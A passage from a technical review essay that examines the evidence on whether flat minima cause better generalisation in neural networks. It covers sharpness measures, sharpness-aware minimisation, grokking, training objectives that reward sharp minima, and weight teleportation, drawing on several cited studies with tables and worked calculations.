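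Because the seeds match, the differences between recipes cannot come from the starting weights or the order of the data. The recipe causes the changes in both sharpness and accuracy. But each recipe also changes the function that the network learns, so the experiment cannot show whether sharpness itself affects accuracy. The researchers describe the causal relationship between recipe, function and sharpness as unresolved. If one accepts the measures, however, the results contradict the claim that these recipes improve generalisation by flattening the minimum.

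### Is the baseline flat only because it is confident?

The main reason to doubt the sharpness measures is that confident classifiers look flat on them. Unregularised networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the baseline might look flat because it is overconfident, and the regularised networks might look sharp because regularisation kept them from becoming overconfident.

Granziol (2020) argued in *Flatness is a False Friend* that keeping the weights small should make the minimum sharper, as measured by the Hessian. When the loss is low, the curvature is roughly a polynomial in the weights multiplied by a term that shrinks exponentially as the weights grow. The exponential term eventually shrinks faster than the polynomial grows, so larger weights should give lower curvature.

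Granziol trained logistic regression, a model with one layer of weights and no hidden units, on MNIST digits. Without a penalty on large weights, sharpness (λmax) was 12.26 and validation accuracy was 93.48%. With the strongest penalty tested, λmax rose to 15.84 and accuracy to 94.08%. This model's loss has no separate sharp and flat valleys, so a preference for flat valleys cannot explain the better accuracy.

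The effect also appears in deep networks. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) reports λmax for DenseNet, a convolutional network with many shortcut connections, on CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, larger batches led to a larger λmax, as Keskar and colleagues would expect. The regularised networks generalised better than the unregularised ones, even though they tended to have a larger λmax.

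More confident predictions also lower all three sharpness measures that Mason-Williams and colleagues used. The Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness depend on derivatives of the loss that approach 0 as the probability the network gives the correct class approaches 1, and the third measure is a change in the loss itself.

Mason-Williams and colleagues plot training loss against sharpness, but for the image networks they give loss figures only in an experiment with random labels, where the ResNet-18 baseline had an average loss of 0.0001. The training accuracy of the augmented networks sets a lower limit on their loss. If a network misclassifies an image, another class has a higher probability than the correct one, so the correct class has a probability below one half and the loss on that image is above 0.69. A network with 97.7% training accuracy therefore has an average loss of at least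 0.023 × 0.69 ≈ 0.016, about 160 times the baseline's. The augmented networks were at an earlier stage of fitting, and one would expect that alone to make them much sharper.

The SAM radius also points towards this explanation. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the researchers varied ρ and kept the rest of the recipe fixed:

| SAM radius ρ | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
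|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 73.3% | 100% | 0.023 | 22 |
| 0.005 | 74.2% | 100% | 0.082 | 58 |
| 0.025 | 77.4% | 100% | 0.065 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 93% | 8.71 | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 65% | 14.8 | 4,156 |

The Fisher–Rao norm stayed at or below about 0.1 as long as the networks fitted all their training images. It rose 80-fold between ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.25, where training accuracy fell to 93%. At the smallest radius, the network was both flatter and more accurate than the baseline. The largest increases in sharpness in this study therefore occurred where the network no longer fitted all the training data. Sharpness also increased two to four times among networks with 100% training accuracy, but this could still reflect differences in loss that the accuracy does not reveal.

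The paper includes three controls that bear on the objection, but none of them settles it:

- The researchers computed sharpness for the augmented networks on the original images as well as on the augmented ones. For ResNet-18 with augmentation, the Fisher–Rao norm was 3.96 instead of 3.94. The average-case measure was about 12 times lower on the original images, though still more than 1,000 times the baseline's. This shows that the choice of images does not produce the pattern, but it does not equalise the loss.
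- They compared networks at equal loss in their regression experiments, but a network cannot lower a regression loss by becoming more confident.
- They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 100% random labels. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy with nearly the same loss, between 0.00010 and 0.00011.

The random-label experiment comes closest to a comparison at equal loss, but it varies the labels instead of the training settings. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 283. We can infer little about the minimum from this rise, because the researchers computed sharpness on the training set with its original labels. A network that has memorised random labels gets most of the original labels wrong, so its loss on that set is high and its weights are not at a minimum. This problem affects relative flatness less, because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss in the last layer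 depends on the predicted probabilities and not on the labels.

Relative flatness, a measure on which higher values mean sharper minima, rose only from 34 to 47 as the share of random labels went from 0% to 100%. At nearly equal loss, networks trained on fully random labels, which had learned nothing useful, were therefore about 40% sharper than normally trained ones. This difference is in the direction the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. Augmentation made the network much more accurate, yet raised the same measure more than 80-fold. The comparison suggests, but cannot prove, that much of the increase under augmentation comes from the higher training loss. Testing this directly would require training all six recipes to the same loss or computing sharpness with normalised logits, and the study includes neither.

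The confidence objection weakens the claim that good networks have sharper minima, but it doesn't make sharpness a useful practical guide. Someone who used any of the three measures to choose the best of these trained networks would still have picked one of the least accurate recipes.

### Why the studies disagree about SAM

SAM lowered λmax at every batch size that Kaur and colleagues tried, and Foret and colleagues also measured a much lower λmax after SAM. But when Mason-Williams and colleagues used SAM at its standard radius of 0.05, all three sharpness measures rose for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, SAM made ResNet-18 more accurate, but it lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 61.0% to 60.0% while raising its Fisher–Rao norm sevenfold. SAM also made VGG-19 sharper and less accurate on CIFAR-100.

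TinyImageNet was an exception. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, SAM alone raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427. Average-case sharpness also fell slightly, and training accuracy was about 100% with and without SAM. For a pretrained VGG-19, SAM raised accuracy from 60.4% to 63.8%, and the changes in sharpness were too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers could not compute relative flatness on this data set because their hardware had too little memory. They also tested only for significant increases in sharpness, so the tests could not confirm a decrease.

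Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures of sharpness. λmax describes the steepest direction, the Fisher–Rao norm describes the direction in which all the weights grow together, and relative flatness describes only the last layer. SAM could flatten the steepest direction and leave the others sharper. Measures can conflict even within one study. On TinyImageNet, weight decay doubled the Fisher–Rao norm of ResNet-18 but lowered its average-case sharpness by 28%.

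The size of the disturbance may matter as well. Mason-Williams and colleagues also plotted the loss over a much wider region around the weights, along two directions. In these plots, regularised networks often had broader basins than the baseline, although they were sharper on the three measures. The researchers argue that SAM gets its results by making a network robust in certain important directions without making it flat overall. This explanation is incomplete, because their average-case measure also covers only the immediate neighbourhood of the weights.

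The stopping rules probably matter more. Kaur and colleagues stopped at 99% training accuracy, when the average loss was still at least about 0.007 by the same calculation as before. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained their baseline to a loss of 0.0001, by which point its growing confidence in its predictions had already made it flatter. λmax also usually drops late in training with cross-entropy loss, so if Kaur and colleagues had trained for longer, the λmax of their networks without SAM might have fallen below that of their networks with SAM.

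The recipes differed in other ways, such as the learning rate, which was 0.005 or 0.05 in the SAM experiments of Kaur and colleagues and 0.001 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues. Batch normalisation and the SAM radius are unlikely to explain the disagreement. ResNet-18 has batch normalisation and the main VGG-11 did not, but SAM also lowered λmax when Kaur and colleagues added batch normalisation. The standard radius of 0.05 lies within the range they tested. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Mason-Williams and colleagues did not measure λmax for their trained networks, and Kaur and colleagues used no other measure of sharpness.

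## What happens when sharpness itself is the training target?

SAM aims to lower the highest training loss near the current weights, and it often raises test accuracy. This does not show that flatter minima cause the gain. When Kaur and colleagues trained with SAM, λmax fell at every batch size, but accuracy usually improved only with small batches. To test the cause more directly, some researchers study networks simple enough to work out the flattest solutions exactly, and others change the training objective to reward sharp minima.

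### Three outcomes for two-layer networks

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of 30 values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. The training set contains 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Wen, Li and Ma use squared error as the loss and measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. They train with SAM on one example at a time because earlier theory shows that this version drifts towards minima with a small trace.

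They compared four designs, including a simplified batch normalisation, which divides each hidden unit's output by its typical size over the training set, and a simplified layer normalisation, which divides all the units' outputs for one example by the length of the vector they form.

| Design | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Result of training with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Perfect generalisation |
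| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, if the training set meets a strict condition | Good generalisation |
| Biases in the hidden layer | No | Very flat, but poor generalisation |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | No | Almost perfect generalisation |

Without biases, the flattest networks that fit the training data have a test loss of at most about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, for d features and n examples. The proof shows that a small Hessian trace forces the weights to be small. Gradient descent with weight decay also generalised perfectly on these networks, and the trace fell during training although the objective did not target it.

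Adding biases breaks the guarantee, and a short calculation shows why. At a minimum with zero squared loss, the trace is twice the average, over the training examples, of the squared length of the gradient of the network's output. For one example x, this squared length is

A²(‖x‖² + 1) + B²,

where A is the length of the list of outgoing weights of the units that x switches on, and B is the length of the list of those units' outputs. The product A × B must be at least 1 for the network to output a label of ±1, so the sum is at least 2√(‖x‖² + 1). With 30 features, this is 2√31 ≈ 11.1, and the trace is at least 22.3.

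Two very different networks reach this lower limit. One has four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two features, and is correct on every input. The other has 100, each responding to a single training example, and outputs 0 for every other input, so it is correct only on the 100 examples it has memorised. Biases make this memorisation possible because they let a unit cut off one corner of the input space, whereas a unit without a bias can only cut through the origin.

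In this design, SAM found a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay did, but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. The comparison is not entirely fair to SAM, because weight decay favours small weights, which help on this task.

With layer normalisation, the flattest solutions again include both a network that generalises perfectly and one that only memorises. This time, SAM found one that generalises. To check that SAM had not lowered the trace simply by enlarging the weights before the normalisation, the researchers limited the length of the first layer's weights and biases to 10, and the result was the same. Since the good and bad solutions are equally flat, low sharpness can't explain why SAM found the good one, and Wen and colleagues do not know what does.

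These results come from small networks on one artificial task, and SAM usually runs on larger batches. But they are enough to refute the general explanation that SAM works because all very flat solutions generalise.

### Flat solutions that are worse than those of gradient descent

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) show in *Flat Minima and Generalization* that these failures occur even without the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks. Their losses are convex, so they have no separate valleys, and they are also smooth. Gradient descent is known to generalise as well as possible in this setting. The paper defines flatness very strictly, requiring the loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

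Their first construction has n training examples and 2ⁿ yes/no features, each of which is "yes" with probability one half. With 20 examples, there are about a million features, and the chance that at least one of them is "no" in every example is about 63%. A weight on a feature adds no loss on examples where the feature is "no", so a model can give such a feature a weight of 1 and still have zero training loss. The training loss also stays at zero if the weights move by a distance of less than ρ. On new data, the feature is "yes" half the time, and on those examples the loss is ½(1 − ρ)², or 0.405 for ρ = 0.1.

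The same problem has a sharp minimum with zero test loss. It lies on the edge of the flat region, where a small step in the wrong direction raises the loss. The centre of that region is flat and also has zero test loss, so flatness is not harmful here, but it does not distinguish the good solutions from the bad ones.

Schliserman and colleagues then ask whether an algorithm that looks for flat minima would end up at a bad one. They analyse gradient descent on the worst-case loss within a radius r, using the exact worst point, which SAM only approximates. If r is slightly larger than ρ, this method quickly reaches a flat minimum, but its test loss can exceed the best possible value by a constant times

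η²(r − ρ)²T,

where η is the learning rate and T the number of steps. In their example, each step moves the weights by η(r − ρ) in a new harmful direction. If η(r − ρ) is 0.01, then 10,000 perpendicular steps add up to a distance of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which is enough to cause a large test loss.

SAM can end at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists, and it can generalise badly. This can happen because SAM always moves the full distance r uphill, however small the gradient is, so a negligible slope can have a large effect on the next step.

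These worst-case constructions need a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of examples, a suitable learning rate, and a radius larger than the flat region. Schliserman and colleagues stress that SAM is not always worse than gradient descent, but their results rule out a general theorem, even one limited to convex losses, that looking for flat minima improves generalisation.

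### What SAM changes besides sharpness

If flattening doesn't fully explain SAM's benefit, other effects of its update may explain the rest. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) looks for such effects in diagonal linear networks, where each feature's coefficient is a product of weights, trained with the logistic loss for two classes. SAM and gradient descent end up with the same classifier when each coefficient is a single weight, but they can end up with different ones when each is a product of two weights, even when trained on a single example.

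Suppose that this example has the features 1 and 2. Gradient descent comes to rely almost entirely on the second, larger feature. Now take a version of SAM that moves every weight uphill by exactly ρ. If the two weights behind a coefficient start at the same positive value w, the uphill move reduces both to w − ρ, and w then changes at a rate proportional to

μ(w − ρ),

where μ is the feature's value. A weight that starts above ρ grows, and one that starts below ρ shrinks until the coefficient vanishes. With ρ = 1 and starting weights of 1.2 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second, the network ends up using only the first, the opposite of what gradient descent does.

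The usual version of SAM, which limits the total length of the uphill move, eventually favours the same features as gradient descent, but it relies on the smaller features first and shifts to the larger ones later. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation of the gradient in the uphill step. The order matters because training always stops at some point. Sharpness at the end of training can't explain these preferences, because with logistic loss the curvature tends to zero for every solution whose confidence keeps growing. Moon and colleagues suggest that this bias may be why SAM is better than gradient descent at learning unusual patterns in the data, but they do not show that it explains SAM's accuracy gains on real tasks.

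SAM also approximates its objective only roughly, because it applies the gradient from the uphill point at the original weights. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) plotted the loss around a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-100. The gradient from the uphill point pointed towards the highest nearby loss more accurately than the ordinary gradient did, but was still often inaccurate. In the paper's simulations, taking several uphill steps could make the direction less accurate, which may be why SAM with several steps performs worse than expected.

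An alternative to SAM measures the loss in several directions within a plane and steps away from the highest value. It was consistently more accurate than SAM across models and data sets, and took almost the same time to train (2.43 hours against 2.40 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100). This is some of the better evidence for the flattening explanation, because if the stated objective is what matters, a method that follows it more closely should work better. The evidence is still indirect, since the new update also changes the path of training.

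Greater flatness does not always bring greater accuracy, though. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100 with different SAM radii, batch sizes and learning rates. A larger radius ρ went with a lower λmax in every setting, but accuracy could fall once the radius became too large. They also derive an upper limit on λmax proportional to the cube root of b/(ρη²), where b is the batch size and η the learning rate, so an eightfold increase in ρ halves the limit. The derivation assumes that ρ is small, and they attribute the lower accuracy at large radii to this assumption failing. A large radius could therefore harm training enough to hide a real benefit from flatness.

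### Rewarding sharp minima

A direct test of whether flatness improves generalisation is to train networks towards sharp minima and see whether they generalise worse. Han and colleagues did this using relative flatness, a measure that, despite its name, is high when the minimum is sharp. They wanted to separate flatness from neural collapse, in which the features of each class form a tight cluster and the clusters spread evenly apart. Flatness and neural collapse both often appear late in the training of networks that generalise well.

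Han and colleagues began with grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers modulo a third, for a million steps. The features began to cluster while the network was only memorising. Relative flatness stayed high until test accuracy began to rise, then dropped sharply. They point out that this timing doesn't prove causation, so they changed the training objective.

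In one experiment, researchers tried to block neural collapse by subtracting a multiple of a clustering measure from the loss, which rewards loose clusters. For each pair of classes, the measure divides the spread of their features by the squared distance between their centres, then sums the results over all pairs. With a weight of 0.001, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 formed much looser clusters but was as accurate and as flat as without the term. A weight of 0.01 made training break down, and with data augmentation the term did not loosen the clusters. The experiment shows that a network can generalise without neural collapse in at least one setting.

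To make the minimum sharp, they trained on

cross-entropy loss − λκ,

where κ is the relative flatness of the last layer and λ is usually 0.01 for the image models. For one training example, they compute κ as

κ = ‖W‖² × ‖φ‖² × [1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²)],

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, φ the features entering it and p₁, …, p_K the predicted class probabilities. Without limits, training could raise κ for ever by enlarging W and φ. The researchers therefore fixed the length of φ at 1 and capped the length of W. They confirmed that these two limits did not affect training without the penalty, and they repeated the runs with three random seeds.

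The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They also used two small language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, fine-tuned on SST-5, where the task is to rate a sentence's sentiment on a five-point scale. Training accuracy was close to 100% with and without the penalty. The last column gives the highest κ that the formula allows under the cap on W.

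| Model and data | Validation accuracy, ordinary training | Validation accuracy with the penalty | κ with the penalty | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% | above 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% | above 600 | 720 |

Han and colleagues then removed the penalty after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 150 on the other data sets. Validation accuracy rose to the level of ordinary training, and κ fell to 1.9 for the ResNet and 313 for the vision transformer. They compare this late improvement to grokking. These experiments are the strongest evidence so far that flatness plays a causal role, because the researchers deliberately raised a specific sharpness measure and accuracy fell in all four models.

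### Does the delay show that flatness is necessary?

The researchers set the length of the delay themselves. In grokking, a network starts to generalise without any change to its training, but the penalised ResNet stayed at about 60% accuracy for as long as the penalty remained. When the researchers removed it, they also raised the learning rate by a factor of three to ten, let it fall gradually afterwards, introduced weight decay and stopped fixing the length of φ. Higher learning rates and weight decay can improve generalisation by themselves, so the recovery can't be credited to removing the penalty alone. The lower accuracy before the removal is better evidence of the penalty's effect.

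The penalty also changes the network's confidence, not only its sharpness. The bracket in the formula for κ is largest when the network gives every class the same probability, so training can raise κ by making the predictions less confident. All four models came close to the highest possible κ, which requires nearly equal probabilities. The reported κ implies that the penalised ResNet gave the correct class a probability of only about 0.2 on a typical training image, or about 0.4 if that κ was calculated with the softened probabilities used in the penalty. It still ranked the correct class first on almost every training image.

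The intervention therefore mainly left the network with low confidence and very large weights in the last layer. Low confidence alone is unlikely to reduce accuracy by 18 points, because label smoothing also lowers confidence and usually does no harm. But the penalty discourages the confident predictions that the cross-entropy loss rewards, a conflict that Han and colleagues note. Training under this conflict may produce worse features, even if the sharpness of the minimum has no effect.

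Accuracy did fall as the intervention got stronger. On CIFAR-10, it was about 75% with a cap of 20 on the length of W, 60% with a cap of 50 and about 50% with a cap of 100, although the last network had not finished fitting its training data. Sharpness could explain this drop, but so could the conflict between the two terms.

Flatness is necessary only if *no* sharp network generalises well, and some of the paper's own runs are close to counterexamples. With λ = 0.001, κ stayed high but validation accuracy was only slightly below the 78% of ordinary training. The researchers describe this as a sharp minimum without a significant loss of performance. Similarly, in Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments, data augmentation raised the relative flatness of a ResNet-18 more than 80-fold and also made it much more accurate. Lower confidence probably caused part of that rise, but it probably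 also caused much of the rise in Han and colleagues' experiment, so it is inconsistent to accept one rise as evidence of sharpness and dismiss the other.

Han and colleagues report that training for flatter minima, by lowering a measure called relative flatness, does not substantially improve generalisation. They attribute this to SGD's existing tendency to find flat minima. On this view, sharpness can harm a network, but ordinary training rarely produces minima sharp enough to do so.

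### What "representative features" concedes

The theory behind relative flatness applies only if the features of new examples are distributed like those of the training examples, and Han and colleagues accept that a flat network can fail otherwise. They estimated how representative the training features were during grokking. The estimate began to improve when validation accuracy began to rise, and became perfect when that accuracy reached 100%.

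This is consistent with the theory, but it means flatness explains less of the generalisation. If the features of new examples fall close to those of training examples with the same label, the network has already solved most of the problem of generalising. A flat last layer then only keeps small differences in the features from changing the answer. In the grokking runs, κ and the quality of the features improved at about the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered.

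Han and colleagues also prove that neural collapse leads to a low κ, and their proof relies on the network becoming more confident. Once the features of each class have collapsed to a point, training can lower the cross-entropy loss by making the last layer's weights larger. This makes κ fall exponentially, although the predicted class for each input stays the same.

### Grokking looks different when one measures basin volume

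*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports the opposite trend for grokking. Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on arithmetic modulo 97 for up to 5,000 epochs, using about a third of the available examples. During training they measured basin volume, the size of the low-loss region around the weights. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose greatly, but the basin shrank steadily. It was already shrinking before test accuracy began to rise. By this measure, grokking moves a network from a flat minimum to a sharp one.

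Both findings can be true, because relative flatness is measured on one layer and basin volume on all the weights. Suppose a network has ten weights, and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the single last-layer weight and 1 along each of the other nine. During training, the first curvature falls to 1 and the other nine rise to 3. Measured on the last layer alone, the minimum has become ten times flatter. But a basin's width in each direction is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature, so its volume has shrunk about 44-fold. The standard sharpness measures also move in opposite directions, with λmax falling from 10 to 3 and the trace rising from 19 to 28.

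The two measures also differ because κ falls as the network's predictions become more confident, while the estimate of basin volume depends mostly on the longest distances. Han and colleagues trained a transformer with strong weight decay on half of the examples, so differences between the networks may explain part of the disagreement.

Fan and colleagues explain the shrinking basin with the data-compression argument for flat minima, which favours networks that are simple to describe. A network at a flat minimum is simple to describe, but so is one that has learned a short rule, as other researchers have shown networks do in modular arithmetic. Such a network may generalise perfectly even if it is very sensitive to changes in its weights. Simplicity would then be the cause of good generalisation, and flatness only one possible sign of simplicity.

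Neither experiment shows that flatness causes grokking. Fan and colleagues do find that flatness helps in other comparisons. For example, SAM produced larger basins than ordinary training and modestly improved accuracy. The steep fall in volume seems specific to modular arithmetic, since longer training on MNIST did not produce it.

### Teleporting to flatter or sharper weights

The cleanest way to change sharpness is to move a partly trained network to other weights that compute the same function, then continue training. Researchers call this teleportation. The move itself changes only the weights and the shape of the loss around them. Rescaling can't change a finished network's test error, but during training it can affect which function the network goes on to learn.

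The two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x shows what the move does. The weights (0.9, 1) and (9, 0.1) both give f(x) = 0.9x, so the loss on the training example is the same. But the trace of the Hessian is 1.8 at the first point and 81 at the second, where the gradient is also about seven times longer. With sufficiently small steps, training from either point ends at f(x) = x, so test error is the same although one minimum is much sharper. Larger networks can fit their training data with many different functions, so the starting point may affect which one training reaches.

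According to *Level Set Teleportation* (2024), teleportation goes back to Armenta and Jodoin, who moved weights at random among equivalent settings. Others later used it to speed up training by moving to points with a large gradient. Zhao, Walters and colleagues used it to test the effect of sharpness in *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023). They measured sharpness as the average loss after random moves of several fixed lengths.

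In one study, researchers first trained 100 three-layer networks from different starting weights on each of three image data sets. The correlation between sharpness and validation loss (Pearson's r) was 0.70 on MNIST, 0.79 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. The sharpness measure does not subtract the loss at the trained weights, so some of this correlation may reflect differences in training loss.

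They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, teleported them once at epoch 20 and continued training, averaging the results over five runs. Moving to flatter weights lowered the validation loss slightly, while moving to sharper weights had no effect. Changing sharpness directly therefore had little influence on validation loss, even though sharpness predicted it almost perfectly among finished networks.

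Equivalent settings of a network's weights form curves, such as ab = 1 in the two-weight network. Zhao and colleagues also measured how strongly these curves bend, and found the opposite pattern. Across the finished networks, bending correlated only weakly with validation loss (−0.05 to −0.23). But moving to points where the curves bend more lowered the validation loss noticeably, and moving to points where they bend less raised it. This does not rule out an effect of sharpness, because sharpness and bending may change together. In the two-weight network, the curve ab = 1 bends most at (1, 1), where the loss is also flattest.

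The moves were also only approximate, because an exact transformation of the required kind usually doesn't exist for the networks in this study. Zhao and colleagues used one that is meant to preserve the loss only on the batch of data used to compute the transformation. The resulting errors act like a warm restart, a sudden temporary increase in the learning rate, which the researchers say makes the effect of sharpness harder to see.

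Truong, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Teleportation on Riemannian Manifolds*, built a training method on the idea. Before each step, it moves to the equivalent weights with the shortest gradient, then takes a SAM-like step. They report better accuracy than SAM on several image tasks, and that earlier teleportation methods, which look for long gradients, do not improve on SGD's final performance. Because the new method also uses a SAM-like update and a different geometry for the weights at every step, its gain over SAM can't be attributed to the move to flatter weights alone.

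In a ReLU network, an experiment can change sharpness while keeping the outputs the same on all inputs, by scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor. But this also changes how fast each layer learns. If a layer's weights grow tenfold, their gradient shrinks tenfold, so each SGD step makes a proportional change one hundredth as large. That layer almost stops learning, while the next one learns much faster. Any difference in test error could therefore come from the change in learning speeds instead of the sharpness of the minimum.
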